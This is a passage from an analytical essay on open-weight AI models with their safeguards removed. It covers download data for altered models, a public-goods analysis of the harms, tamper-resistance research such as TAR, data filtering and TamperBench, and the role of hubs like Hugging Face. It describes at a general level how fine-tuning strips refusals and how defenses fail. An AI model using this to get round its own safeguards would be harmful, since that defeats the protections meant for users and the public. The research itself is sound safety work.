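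That explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they never saw the conversations. They relied on an automatic classifier that labeled about 0.25 percent of prompts, from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The role-play category also combines games, character dialogue and adult content, so a dungeon adventure and a simulated marriage would both count. Closed models still served 42 percent of role-play traffic near the end of the study, down from about 70 percent in May 2025, so much of it still happens under a large company's rules.

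OpenRouter's data doesn't cover models that people run themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models, the kind people most often run at home, may be gaining users overall even while their share on OpenRouter falls. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) captures some of this use. It counted 320,102 self-run language-model services detectable from the public internet, which would not include a model running privately on a laptop.

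### What a home computer can run

The memory that a model needs depends mainly on how many parameters, or weights, it has and how precisely the computer stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The most common altered model in Sokhansanj's data has 8.1 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it takes up about 16 gigabytes, close to the most common storage size Sokhansanj found, 15.8 gigabytes. Compressing it to 4 bits per parameter reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. A conversation needs some additional memory, but an ordinary laptop has enough. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing around $400 can now even be used to remove a model's safeguards, WYSU reports.

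Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite an older estimate of 6 to 12 months. Both estimates compare the best models of each kind, but hardly anybody can run the best open models at home.

According to Taboga, Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model performance when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it as an open model in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 350 times as many as the typical altered model, and would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Moonshot AI itself had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing power.

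The lag is therefore longer than four months for someone with a laptop, but not for someone who can rent a cluster of specialized computers. How much this matters depends on what the person wants to do. Finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software is hard enough that the difference between a small model and the best one could decide whether the attempt works. But a small model is already good enough for most of what limits on personalization are supposed to prevent, because a threatening letter or a stream of compliments is easy to write.

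### Why most leavers need no skill

Users can download models that others have altered, so one person's changes can reach many people. The 43.1 million downloads in Sokhansanj's study were of models from only 1,303 accounts, and the five most popular accounts received 60.6 percent of the downloads.

Many of these accounts only pass on other people's work. 10a Labs found a 24 percent overlap between the people who remove safeguards and the people who repackage the results. One producer published 192 altered models, and others turned them into about 1,800 compressed copies. Three redistributors made 52 percent of the copies that 10a Labs found. These copies remain even if the producer deletes the original model.

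Some users don't have to install anything. Of the applications that 10a Labs studied, 110 had some connection to the chat app Telegram, where people can message an altered model as they would any other contact.

The number of people who can alter a model is a poor guide to how many can use an altered one. If 99 out of 100 people fail to remove a safeguard but the hundredth succeeds and publishes the altered model, the safeguard may not protect anyone for long. It could still help with obscure models that few people try to alter, or delay the first altered version of a popular one.

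### When one leaver is enough

The harm that results when users leave the limits behind depends on what each limit prevents, so even a perfect count of those users would not show how much their leaving matters. One person who escapes a limit on help with mass-casualty weapons can cause a disaster. With threats and abuse, each additional user who leaves adds some harm. The harm from political polarization depends on how much of society is affected, while emotional dependency mostly hurts the user.

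The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), an article about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists usually assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that they can combine in other ways. If qᵢ is what person i contributes and Q is the protection that everyone receives, there are three basic cases:

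- Summation: Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ. Everyone's effort counts equally.
- Weakest link: Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ). The smallest contribution decides the outcome.
- Best shot: Q = max(q₁, …, qₙ). The largest contribution decides it.

His example of a weakest link is a low circular island divided like a pie, where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own slice of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody. His example of a best shot is a ring of missile batteries defending a city against a single incoming missile, where one hit is enough.

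Removing safeguards follows the best-shot pattern, except that the result is a public bad. The most successful attempt determines what everyone else can download. Protection against mass-casualty misuse is closer to the island example, since everyone else's care does not make up for one person who succeeds.

Hirshleifer concluded that people neglect weakest-link goods less than the standard theory predicts, because an islander who skimps on his own flood wall gets flooded too. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone planning a massacre, who wants the harm that the limits are meant to prevent.

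Real leavers differ from a gap in a sea wall in one respect. Almost none of them will attempt anything of the kind, and most who attempt it will fail, so the number of leavers still matters. Suppose that n people leave and that each has the same small, independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, a million people leave, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and P is about 63 percent. If half as many leave, P falls to about 39 percent, and if a tenth as many leave, it falls to a little under 10 percent. So keeping people from leaving helps in this example, even though a single leaver could be enough.

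However, this result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone is equally dangerous. If instead 999,990 of the million are harmless and the other ten each have a 10 percent chance of success, the expected number of catastrophes is still one, and the chance of at least one is about 65 percent. But a limit that keeps half a million casual users from leaving, and none of those ten, would not reduce the risk. This second case is probably closer to the truth for deliberate mass killing, because someone determined enough to carry it out would also be determined enough to download a model.

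### When the harm grows with the numbers

Threats and abuse come closer to Hirshleifer's summation case, in which the total is the sum of what each person contributes. If the users who leave the limits behind were all alike, a limit that stopped half of them would prevent half the harm, so it would make no sense to dismiss it because the other half got around it.

One person who uses an altered model to mass-produce misogynistic comments, as Kirk and colleagues feared, could do more harm than thousands who use one to write rude poems. 10a Labs identified 411 explicitly malicious applications, but that count doesn't measure how many people they have hurt. The evidence of actual harm is still anecdotal. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted AI help with scam calls and another directed them to software for removing safeguards. It also describes several X accounts that used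 altered models to make pornography, and mentions security researchers and police as legitimate users.

Polarization is different again, because the harm depends on the share of people whose assistants tell them only what their side believes, and perhaps on whether those people mostly talk to each other. If 1 percent of users leave the limits behind, a requirement to present several viewpoints still applies to the other 99 percent. Those who leave would hardly change an election if they were scattered, but they might if they were concentrated in one town or political movement.

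The number of altered models is probably a poor measure of this kind of harm. A user who wants an assistant that shares her politics can switch to another hosted model or, with OpenAI's models, turn off the objectivity default. And if a company with a billion users quietly dropped its rule on opposing views, the change would affect more people than have ever downloaded an altered model.

### When the leaver is the one harmed

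Limits on flattery and emotional dependency mainly protect each user from her own model and do little for anyone else, so Hirshleifer's scheme no longer applies. If 1 percent of users abandon these limits, the other 99 percent are as safe as before.

But the users who leave may be the ones who most needed the protection. Someone who has come to rely on an assistant as a devoted companion has a reason to go elsewhere when a rule discourages it from acting as one, while someone who uses it for spreadsheets has little reason to care.

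Coverage is the share of a group that remains under the limit, and an average across all users can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 2 percent of them are at particular risk of dependency, and 1 percent of all users leave.

| | All users | At-risk group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Leavers, if leaving is random | 100 | 2 | 98 |
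| Coverage, if leaving is random | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Leavers, if all are at risk | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Coverage, if all are at risk | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A provider that looked only at the first column would see no difference between the two cases, although in one of them half of the vulnerable users have lost the safeguard. In general, if a share ℓ of users leaves, a fraction s of the leavers belongs to the at-risk group, and that group makes up a share g of all users, then

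coverage of the group = 1 − sℓ ÷ g

If only half of the leavers were at risk, coverage of the group would be 75 percent.

It is not known whether the people who actually leave are more vulnerable than the average user. Role-play makes up a large share of open-weight model use, which may be partly because some people want companionship, but enthusiasm for interactive fiction would explain it just as well. If most of those who leave are programmers, hobbyists and people with confidential documents, vulnerable users may be more likely than average to stay within the limits. That was more plausible when leaving took technical skill, but people can now chat with an altered model on a messaging app, so the need for skill no longer keeps many people out.

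Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska, said on WYSU that an altered model might endanger a lonely person. He was less worried about the information than about how enthusiastically some of these models respond to a violent plan. A user with no other company might be encouraged at every step. Such a case starts as harm to the user and ends as harm to other people, so these kinds of harm are not always separate.

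### What does leaving add?

An altered model can be involved in a harm without causing it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that researchers look at marginal risk, which is how much open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond the risk that already exists with closed models or older technology such as web search.

How much risk leaving adds depends on what the leavers could have done without the model. In the first worked example, a million leavers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, gave a 63 percent chance of at least one. If each person's chance would have been nine-tenths as high anyway, with a search engine and a library, the risk without any leavers would have been about 59 percent, and leaving would have added only 4 percentage points. If they would have had no chance without the model, leaving would have added all 63 points.

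Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that in most cases it did not clearly establish how much risk open models add. They thought the added risk was low for some uses, such as automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where society had experience with earlier tools. They attributed much of the disagreement over open models to studies that examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

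Their review is from February 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defenses improved. The weak evidence they found then does not prove that the risk is low in late 2026. But newer evidence often has the same gap. Sokhansanj's 80 percent compliance rate shows that altered models will answer dangerous questions, but not that their answers are better than what a search would have found. WYSU reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Even if the claim is true, the model may not have provided any new information.

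Users can also get around the limits on closed models by jailbreaking them. Davies found that jailbreaks for ordinary harmful content took only minutes, so a persistent user seeking such content gains little by leaving a hosted service. Users gain more by leaving in biology, where hosted safeguards are much stronger. The capability gap reduces the benefit of leaving, since a home user avoids refusals but gives up some of the best models' knowledge and skill.

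The test's baseline moves because each open-weight model, once public, becomes part of what people can already do. If each new release is compared only with the last one, every step can look harmless while the total increase becomes large. Comparing each release with a world that had no open-weight models would avoid this problem, but nobody can return to that world by recalling the models already released. The choice of baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model needs to compare it with the last release, while a government judging the whole practice of open release needs something closer to a comparison with no open-weight models.

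Kapoor and colleagues wrote about intentional misuse, which does not include a user becoming attached to a flattering model. The same subtraction works for her, but only if the baseline is what she would realistically use instead. Hosted assistants flatter people too, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed. Leaving a hosted service might make little difference to her, and it might even help if that service was designed to keep her talking.

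The user who wants to threaten her neighbor could write the letter herself in five minutes. An altered model helps if she wants to send him a different letter every day for a year, or one to every house on the street.

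## Can a limit be built into a model so that it survives modification?

When someone runs a model on their own computer, only limits built into the weights can still apply. A little further training can remove the limits that ordinary safety training puts there. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that withstand more training.

Developers can't make a safeguard permanent, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will remove any safeguard. They can only raise its tamper resistance, the effort someone who has the model's weights needs to remove it. Researchers usually measure that effort in training steps. In each step, the training software runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to fit them.

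*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) limits the attacks a safeguard must withstand by assuming that no attacker will spend a large fraction of what the model originally cost to train, since an attacker with that much money could train a new model without safeguards. It also requires a protected model to stay useful, because overwriting the weights with random noise would make a model extremely tamper-resistant but unable to do anything.

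Steps are only a rough guide to cost. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle it is to obtain suitable training examples. The cost also falls on one person, who can then publish the result. If removing a safeguard costs C and n people download the altered model, then

cost per user = C ÷ n

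As a hypothetical example, if removing a limit from a model costs $20,000 and 10,000 people download the modified version, the removal costs $2 per user. Tamper resistance doesn't add to the cost of copying the model once the limit has been removed.

### Training against simulated tampering

One way to make a safeguard last is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa and colleagues call their version of this TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It works in four steps:

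1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests or to do badly on questions about a dangerous subject.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material.
3. The developer measures how well the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that the same attack would have achieved less, while trying to preserve its performance on ordinary material.

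The last three steps then repeat many times with different attacks. Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The L terms are losses, numbers that training tries to make as small as possible.

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that the model has after the simulated attacker has finished with it.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which the developer computes on a set of harmful examples, D_TR. It is small when the safeguard still works.
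- E is the average over the different simulated attacks.
- L_retain is the loss on a set of ordinary examples, D_retain. It grows when the model gets worse at everything else.
- λ_TR and λ_retain are weightings that determine how much each of the two goals counts.

TAR computes the first loss at attack(θ), the model after tampering, whereas ordinary safety training would compute it at θ, the model as released. A safeguard that tampering removes therefore doesn't lower this loss.

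The second loss has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G(x)‖²]

Here x is an ordinary example and E is now the average over such examples. L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next word. The other term penalizes the squared distance between the model's internal activity, h_θ(x), and the activity it had after step 1, h_G(x). This discourages changes to how the model processes harmless text.

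Computing exactly how each original weight affected the outcome of a whole simulated attack would be impractical, so TAR approximates that effect by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the original weights.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, but the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards the model for remaining uncertain after the attack, with its predictions spread evenly over many possible next words. This uncertainty eventually lasted through the entire simulated attack. For refusals, TAR uses a different loss that favors refusing over complying.

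The claims for TAR became more modest between versions of the paper. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) wrote in their abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands" of steps, and they mentioned attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the text. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and lowered their example of a reasonable limit on the attacker from between 1,000 and 5,000 steps to 500. Rival defenses did worse in the later version. After the attacks, one of them averaged 60.1 percent on questions about dangerous biology in 2024 and 65.8 percent in 2025, which suggests that the second set of attacks was stronger.

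The 2025 results come from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests are multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Random guessing would score 25 percent. A lower score after the attacks means a better safeguard.

| Subject | No defense | Best rival after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge without a defense | General knowledge with TAR |
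|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR did far better than competing methods, though it lowered general-knowledge scores by 8 to 13 percentage points. But the scores after the attacks are averages over up to 26 attacks, and a real attacker would use whichever works best. If 22 attacks had left the biology score at 28 percent and four had restored it to 70 percent, the average would still be about 34 percent.

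Outside teams reported problems with TAR. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) decided against using it for comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because it required a lot of computation and was delicate. They add that two other groups found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples, but in tests by others, the best defenses added after pretraining last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

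### Leaving the material out before training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. They reasoned that an attacker would find it harder to teach a model a subject from scratch than to restore knowledge that safety training had suppressed.

The researchers first had another language model compile a list of terms from about 24,000 papers on potentially dangerous biology. Their software then searched every training document for these terms. Over 90 percent of documents passed immediately. Those with two or more of the terms could go on to a small classifier, a program that judges what a text is about, so that a health leaflet on coughing would not be removed just for mentioning pathogens. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model.

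They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, a little smaller than the typical altered model people download today. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, about 8 percent of the main training set. Many of those documents were harmless, but the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

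The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on dangerous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as existing defenses had. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless text, and the filtered ones regained no dangerous knowledge, while a leading rival defense quickly wore off. Filtering therefore also guards against accidentally removing a safeguard, at least when the safeguard consists of missing knowledge.

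But a model can use information it never learned if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, aiming for questions that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A second defense, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the dangerous subject comes up, kept them from using the supplied text this way, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

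This weakness matters more as models learn to search the web for themselves. Keeping a model ignorant may still help, since human experts are better than laypeople at finding answers in their own field, and the same might be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The test questions and the 24,000 papers belong to a larger research collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous material might require rarer expertise to produce. Nobody has worked out how much such data an attacker would need. The experiments covered only one subject, in fairly small models that had not gone through the usual training to follow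 instructions.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss-120b, its large open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They removed the refusals from both so that the test would measure each model's knowledge.

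On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. It should have done worse if the filtering had worked, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had brought no "easy wins". They add that, on a more hopeful interpretation, attackers may not gain much either by simply training gpt-oss on more biology.

This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues because, unlike the other team, they tried to remove every document containing the targeted information and accepted the loss of many harmless texts. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, removing only half of them leaves 500 from which the model can learn it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering probably depends on how the developer does it, but add that precise comparisons are difficult because companies often don't publish how much data they removed.

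OpenAI also, in effect, treated the refusals trained into its model as removable and tested whether the model would be acceptable without them. Wallace and colleagues simulated an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming its abilities, then trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model mostly scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold, and only slightly above the best existing open-weight models in biology. These results contributed to the decision to release the original model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

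### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Each team had tested its own defense in its own way, so nobody could say which was best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, which represents users who damage a safeguard by accident. The others were deliberate attacks, most of which changed the weights. For each model and attack, the study tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result.

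They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. They scored usefulness with 560 questions from a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its usefulness score. Without this rule, the results would have been misleading. For example, one model appeared very harmful after an unrestricted attack, but its usefulness score had fallen from 59 percent to 18 percent, so its harmful answers may not have been much use.

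Every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses, and only two of these showed any improvement over the undefended version:

- TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, from 0.88. But before anyone had tampered with it, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on usefulness, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.
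- A method called CRL kept the model useful and lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against deliberate attacks it made practically no difference.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models. After deliberate attacks, four of the seven left two of the models within 0.04 of the undefended score. Another two ruined the Llama models' usefulness and still left them harmful after an attack. TAR reduced the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

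The full-strength attack overcame every defense in this comparison, but the defenses did better against a much weaker version that used few training steps and very little harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defense, Booster, for this weaker attack, and it lowered one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 but another's only to 0.41.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests found two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, about as easy to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models kept refusing harmful requests, so their results are evidence that developers can't currently make refusals last, but not evidence against the filtering method of O'Brien and colleagues. Resistance to fine-tuning also isn't enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, found that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning remained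 brittle against less demanding tampering that involves no training.

### Stopping a model from learning later

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) proposes a method meant to make a model bad at learning a forbidden subject after its release. Earlier "unlearning" methods suppress a model's dangerous answers, but the model may still learn quickly from new examples.

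Training depends on gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Li and colleagues briefly train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and note which internal units become more active. They then push those units in the original model into a range where small changes in their input barely affect their output. The gradients almost vanish in that range, so later training on the forbidden subject has little signal to learn from. The model also has to keep its normal abilities, and in tests on three models it could still learn harmless material.

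After the attack, an undefended model scored 65.4 percent on questions about dangerous biology. The new method reduced that score to 34.1 percent, and the best rival defense reduced it to 34.8 percent. In cybersecurity, the scores were 30.2 percent with the new method and 31.1 percent with the best rival. These gains over the best rival are small, and the attacks lasted no more than 150 steps.

Another test used facts about 20 authors that the models had never learned, and lower scores meant a stronger defense. On Qwen3.5-9B, one of the largest models tested, the defense failed when the attacker's examples differed from the developer's. The defended model scored 92.9 percent after the attack, slightly worse than the undefended model's 90.9 percent. The score was much better, at 45.1 percent, when the developer had prepared with exactly the examples the attacker later used, but real developers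 can't count on having those examples.

These figures also depend heavily on the attack. In tests by Li and colleagues, an older unlearning method called RMU kept the biology score down to 34.8 percent. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested the same method, the score climbed back to 64.9 percent, not far below the undefended model's 70.5. The two teams used different models, but the strength of the attacks probably explains much of the gap. Until an outside team has tested the new method against longer attacks, there is little reason to expect it to withstand more than the several hundred steps that earlier defenses did. The method also targets what a model knows, which most limits on personalization do not.

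### Why missing knowledge lasts and good habits don't

Casper and colleagues distinguish filtering whole technical domains, which survives modification, from filtering for propensities, which doesn't. This distinction matters more for layered limits than any single defense, because most of those limits are about propensities.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked several models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The teams that worked on this kind of filtering had found that it sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suspected that a model needs some understanding of bad behavior to avoid it.

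O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities but not of knowledge. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can find most of the places where it appears. A propensity such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can draw on almost anything in the training data. They also count "aligning with a particular set of principles" as a propensity, which almost exactly describes personalization to a user's values. They present all this as speculation, and it rests on a handful of small models, but it fits the other results.

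To restore biology knowledge that a model lacks, an attacker needs documents that contain it, and these may be expensive or hard to find. To change a model's habits, an attacker needs only examples of the new habit, and the model can already produce most of their content. David Rozado made RightWingGPT this way, starting from a few hundred hand-picked answers. A lack of data might therefore stop someone who wants a model with weapons expertise, but not someone who wants a flattering or partisan one.

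The 2024 formula from the three-tier framework, O = F ∩ T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ A, helps to show what a developer could achieve. When a user removes every safeguard at home, the upper tiers' sets, T₁ and T₂, no longer restrict what she gets, and she is left with

O = F ∩ A

Filtering shrinks F, the set of answers the model can produce. A limit that relies on the model's ignorance can therefore survive only if the developer can remove the forbidden answers without also removing answers that people legitimately want. Some biology may meet that condition, although a vaccine researcher who runs the model on her own computer would lose useful knowledge along with everyone else. Cybersecurity is harder because people need much the same knowledge to find a flaw whether they want to repair it or exploit it.

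### The three requests again

The most serious of the user's three requests is (c), the threats against her neighbor. It falls under Tier One, so a durable safeguard would be most welcome here. But writing a threatening letter requires no specialist knowledge, only an idea of what people fear, how angry people write and how to insert a name. A model could learn this from crime novels, court reports and history books, and a developer who removed all of them would have a much less capable model. If it still wrote unconvincing threats, the user could paste in an example, just as O'Brien and colleagues supplied scientific abstracts.

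Tier One restrictions therefore fall into two kinds that the law does not distinguish. The 2023 framework gives bomb-making advice as an example of what a provider might bar at that level, and such advice depends partly on technical knowledge that a filter could remove. Threats and incitement depend on ordinary language. A developer might be able to make restrictions on technical knowledge last, but nobody has shown how to do this for restrictions on threats and incitement.

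A developer can't block request (b), for advice that never presents opposing views, by keeping the model ignorant of one side's arguments. The provider of the user's app requires the model to present opposing views, and removing those arguments from the training data would make it less able to do so. But any model that can write a balanced answer can also write either side alone, since each side is part of that answer. The user could even delete the half she dislikes without modifying the model.

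A model required to present opposing arguments must both know them and volunteer them. Someone tampering with the model only has to change its habit of volunteering them. The same applies to a rule that a companion app must encourage its users to see their friends, or that an adviser must mention a plan's weaknesses. Filtering training data is the wrong kind of safeguard for such requirements because it only limits what the model knows.

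Request (a), for a blunt adviser who speaks from within her religion, is allowed, so the danger here is a safeguard that blocks it. If a developer found a way to make political and religious neutrality survive fine-tuning, her provider could no longer grant the religious standpoint that it permits.

### Could a habit go deeper?

Defenders of built-in limits can reply that developers have been adding good habits too late. Most safety training comes after pretraining, when the model has already trained on trillions of tokens of text, including people insulting, flattering and preaching to each other. A habit that formed alongside the model's knowledge might be harder to separate from it. Casper and colleagues suggest that the choice of pretraining data could shape a model's propensities as well as its knowledge, and that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers ran them for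 longer or during pretraining.

The existing evidence is discouraging but thin. Filtering toxic text out of training data was an attempt at something like this, and the resulting models did not reliably resist fine-tuning. One model in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* had also received its safety training during pretraining and was among those that proved brittle, but it had only 1.7 billion parameters. The failure of removing bad examples also doesn't prove that adding a very large number of good ones, such as essays that always present the other side, would fail.

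Even so, there is reason to doubt that a deeply trained habit of balance would last. The filtered biology models were hard to tamper with because they lacked knowledge that an attacker had to supply. A model trained for balance would still know how to argue one side, and an attacker could have another model write as many one-sided examples as she needed. If deeper training raised the number of examples needed to undo the habit from several hundred to several tens of thousands, that would be a large improvement by the standards of this research, but the attack might still cost very little money.

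Pretraining also happens too early for most of the decisions in the framework. A developer pretrains a model once, before anyone knows which companies will build on it or where its users live. Tier Two varies from provider to provider, and even Tier One varies between countries. Deep pretraining could at best preserve one set of behaviors for everyone. It would shift decisions from application providers and legislators to the few companies that can afford to pretrain a large model.

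Weaker tamper resistance could still help people who never meant to remove a limit. CRL reduced the harm from innocent fine-tuning, although it did nothing against determined attackers, and Booster sometimes worked well when there were few harmful examples. A shop that fine-tunes a customer-service model on its own computers has nobody to check the result, but it may only need a defense that survives fine-tuning on a few hundred polite conversations.

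## Can distribution channels enforce the limits?

Developers can't yet make most limits survive when users alter a model, but other companies can also impose limits. People usually get an altered model through a distribution channel, an intermediary such as a website that stores the file, a company that runs the model, an app store, a device maker or a payment company. Any of these can refuse to support the model.

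*Expanding the debate about content moderation* (Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2020) describes how such refusals combine into "stacks", in which one company must obey another's rules. A social network that people mostly use on their phones has to satisfy Apple or lose its place in the App Store. Its users are therefore subject to both companies' rules and often can't tell which company made a given rule. Deeper in the stack, the internet company Cloudflare announced in 2017 that it would no longer serve the Daily Stormer, a white nationalist site. Cloudflare's chief executive publicly lamented having the power to make that decision.

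Kirk and colleagues compared a model provider's power over the applications built on its model to this kind of "stacked moderation". They wrote that "limiting reach and exposure is a powerful lever for change". A provider that publishes its weights gives up most of that power. Tse and colleagues conclude that distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the model then become the main remaining levers.

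A distribution channel affects how many people get a model, but it does not change the answers the model gives to someone who already has it.

### What each channel can see and refuse

| Channel | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Files, names, descriptions, uploaders' accounts and download counts | To store a model, or to release it to people it has not approved |
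| Inference host | The model it runs and, if it chooses to look, the requests and answers | To run a model, answer a request or serve a customer |
| App store | The app, its description and its developer's account | To list the app |
| Device maker | The system software and, on some devices, which programs the owner installs | To run programs it has not approved, if it designed the device that way |
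| Payment company | The business it serves and that business's transactions | To process payments |

Of these, only an inference host is well placed to see what users ask a model to do. The others have to judge a model or an app by its name, its description, their own tests or other people's complaints.

The *Hugging Face Content Policy* entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, summarizes the rules of the biggest hub. Hugging Face bans all sexual material involving minors and anything that breaks applicable law. Before people upload something that others could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, they must take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. It can also act against material outside its listed categories after assessing emerging risks case by case.

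Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes consent as the central value behind the company's rules, covering both what users see and how the platform represents people's identities. This principle works well against fake nude pictures of real people. It is less useful against an AI adviser trained to flatter its user or share her prejudices, because she has consented to that behavior.

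These rules mostly concern harmful uses and harmful content, but a model altered to stop refusing requests can help a novelist, a security tester or a stalker. Sokhansanj's search found thousands of such models on Hugging Face.

A model with an extremist persona is more likely to break a hub's rules. GitHub prohibits anything that furthers terrorism or violent extremism, including recruitment, propaganda and praise for violent groups or their acts. A chatbot that recruited for such a group would clearly break this rule. One that argued for fascism without praising a violent group or act might not break it, although Kirk and colleagues suggested that limits on personalization could exclude fascist views altogether.

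Hubs also have trouble enforcing their own rules. Casper and colleagues note that platforms like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that violate their policies, and list testing thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem. But some violations are easy to find. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site that people had explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. The file names included this purpose, so a simple text search might have found the models.

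### How Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan

The best-known case of a hub restricting a language model because of its persona is from 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber, trained GPT-4chan on posts from the politics section of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and had it post there. Kirk and colleagues later cited it as an example of how someone could produce extremely toxic language on a large scale.

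Hugging Face at first kept the model and only switched off the inference widget, which let visitors try it on the model's page without downloading anything. According to the AI Incident Database, Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, said that the model's page and Kilcher's video clearly warned about its problems. He also thought researchers would benefit from testing what a model trained on such data could do, particularly how it compared with GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Kilcher claimed that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

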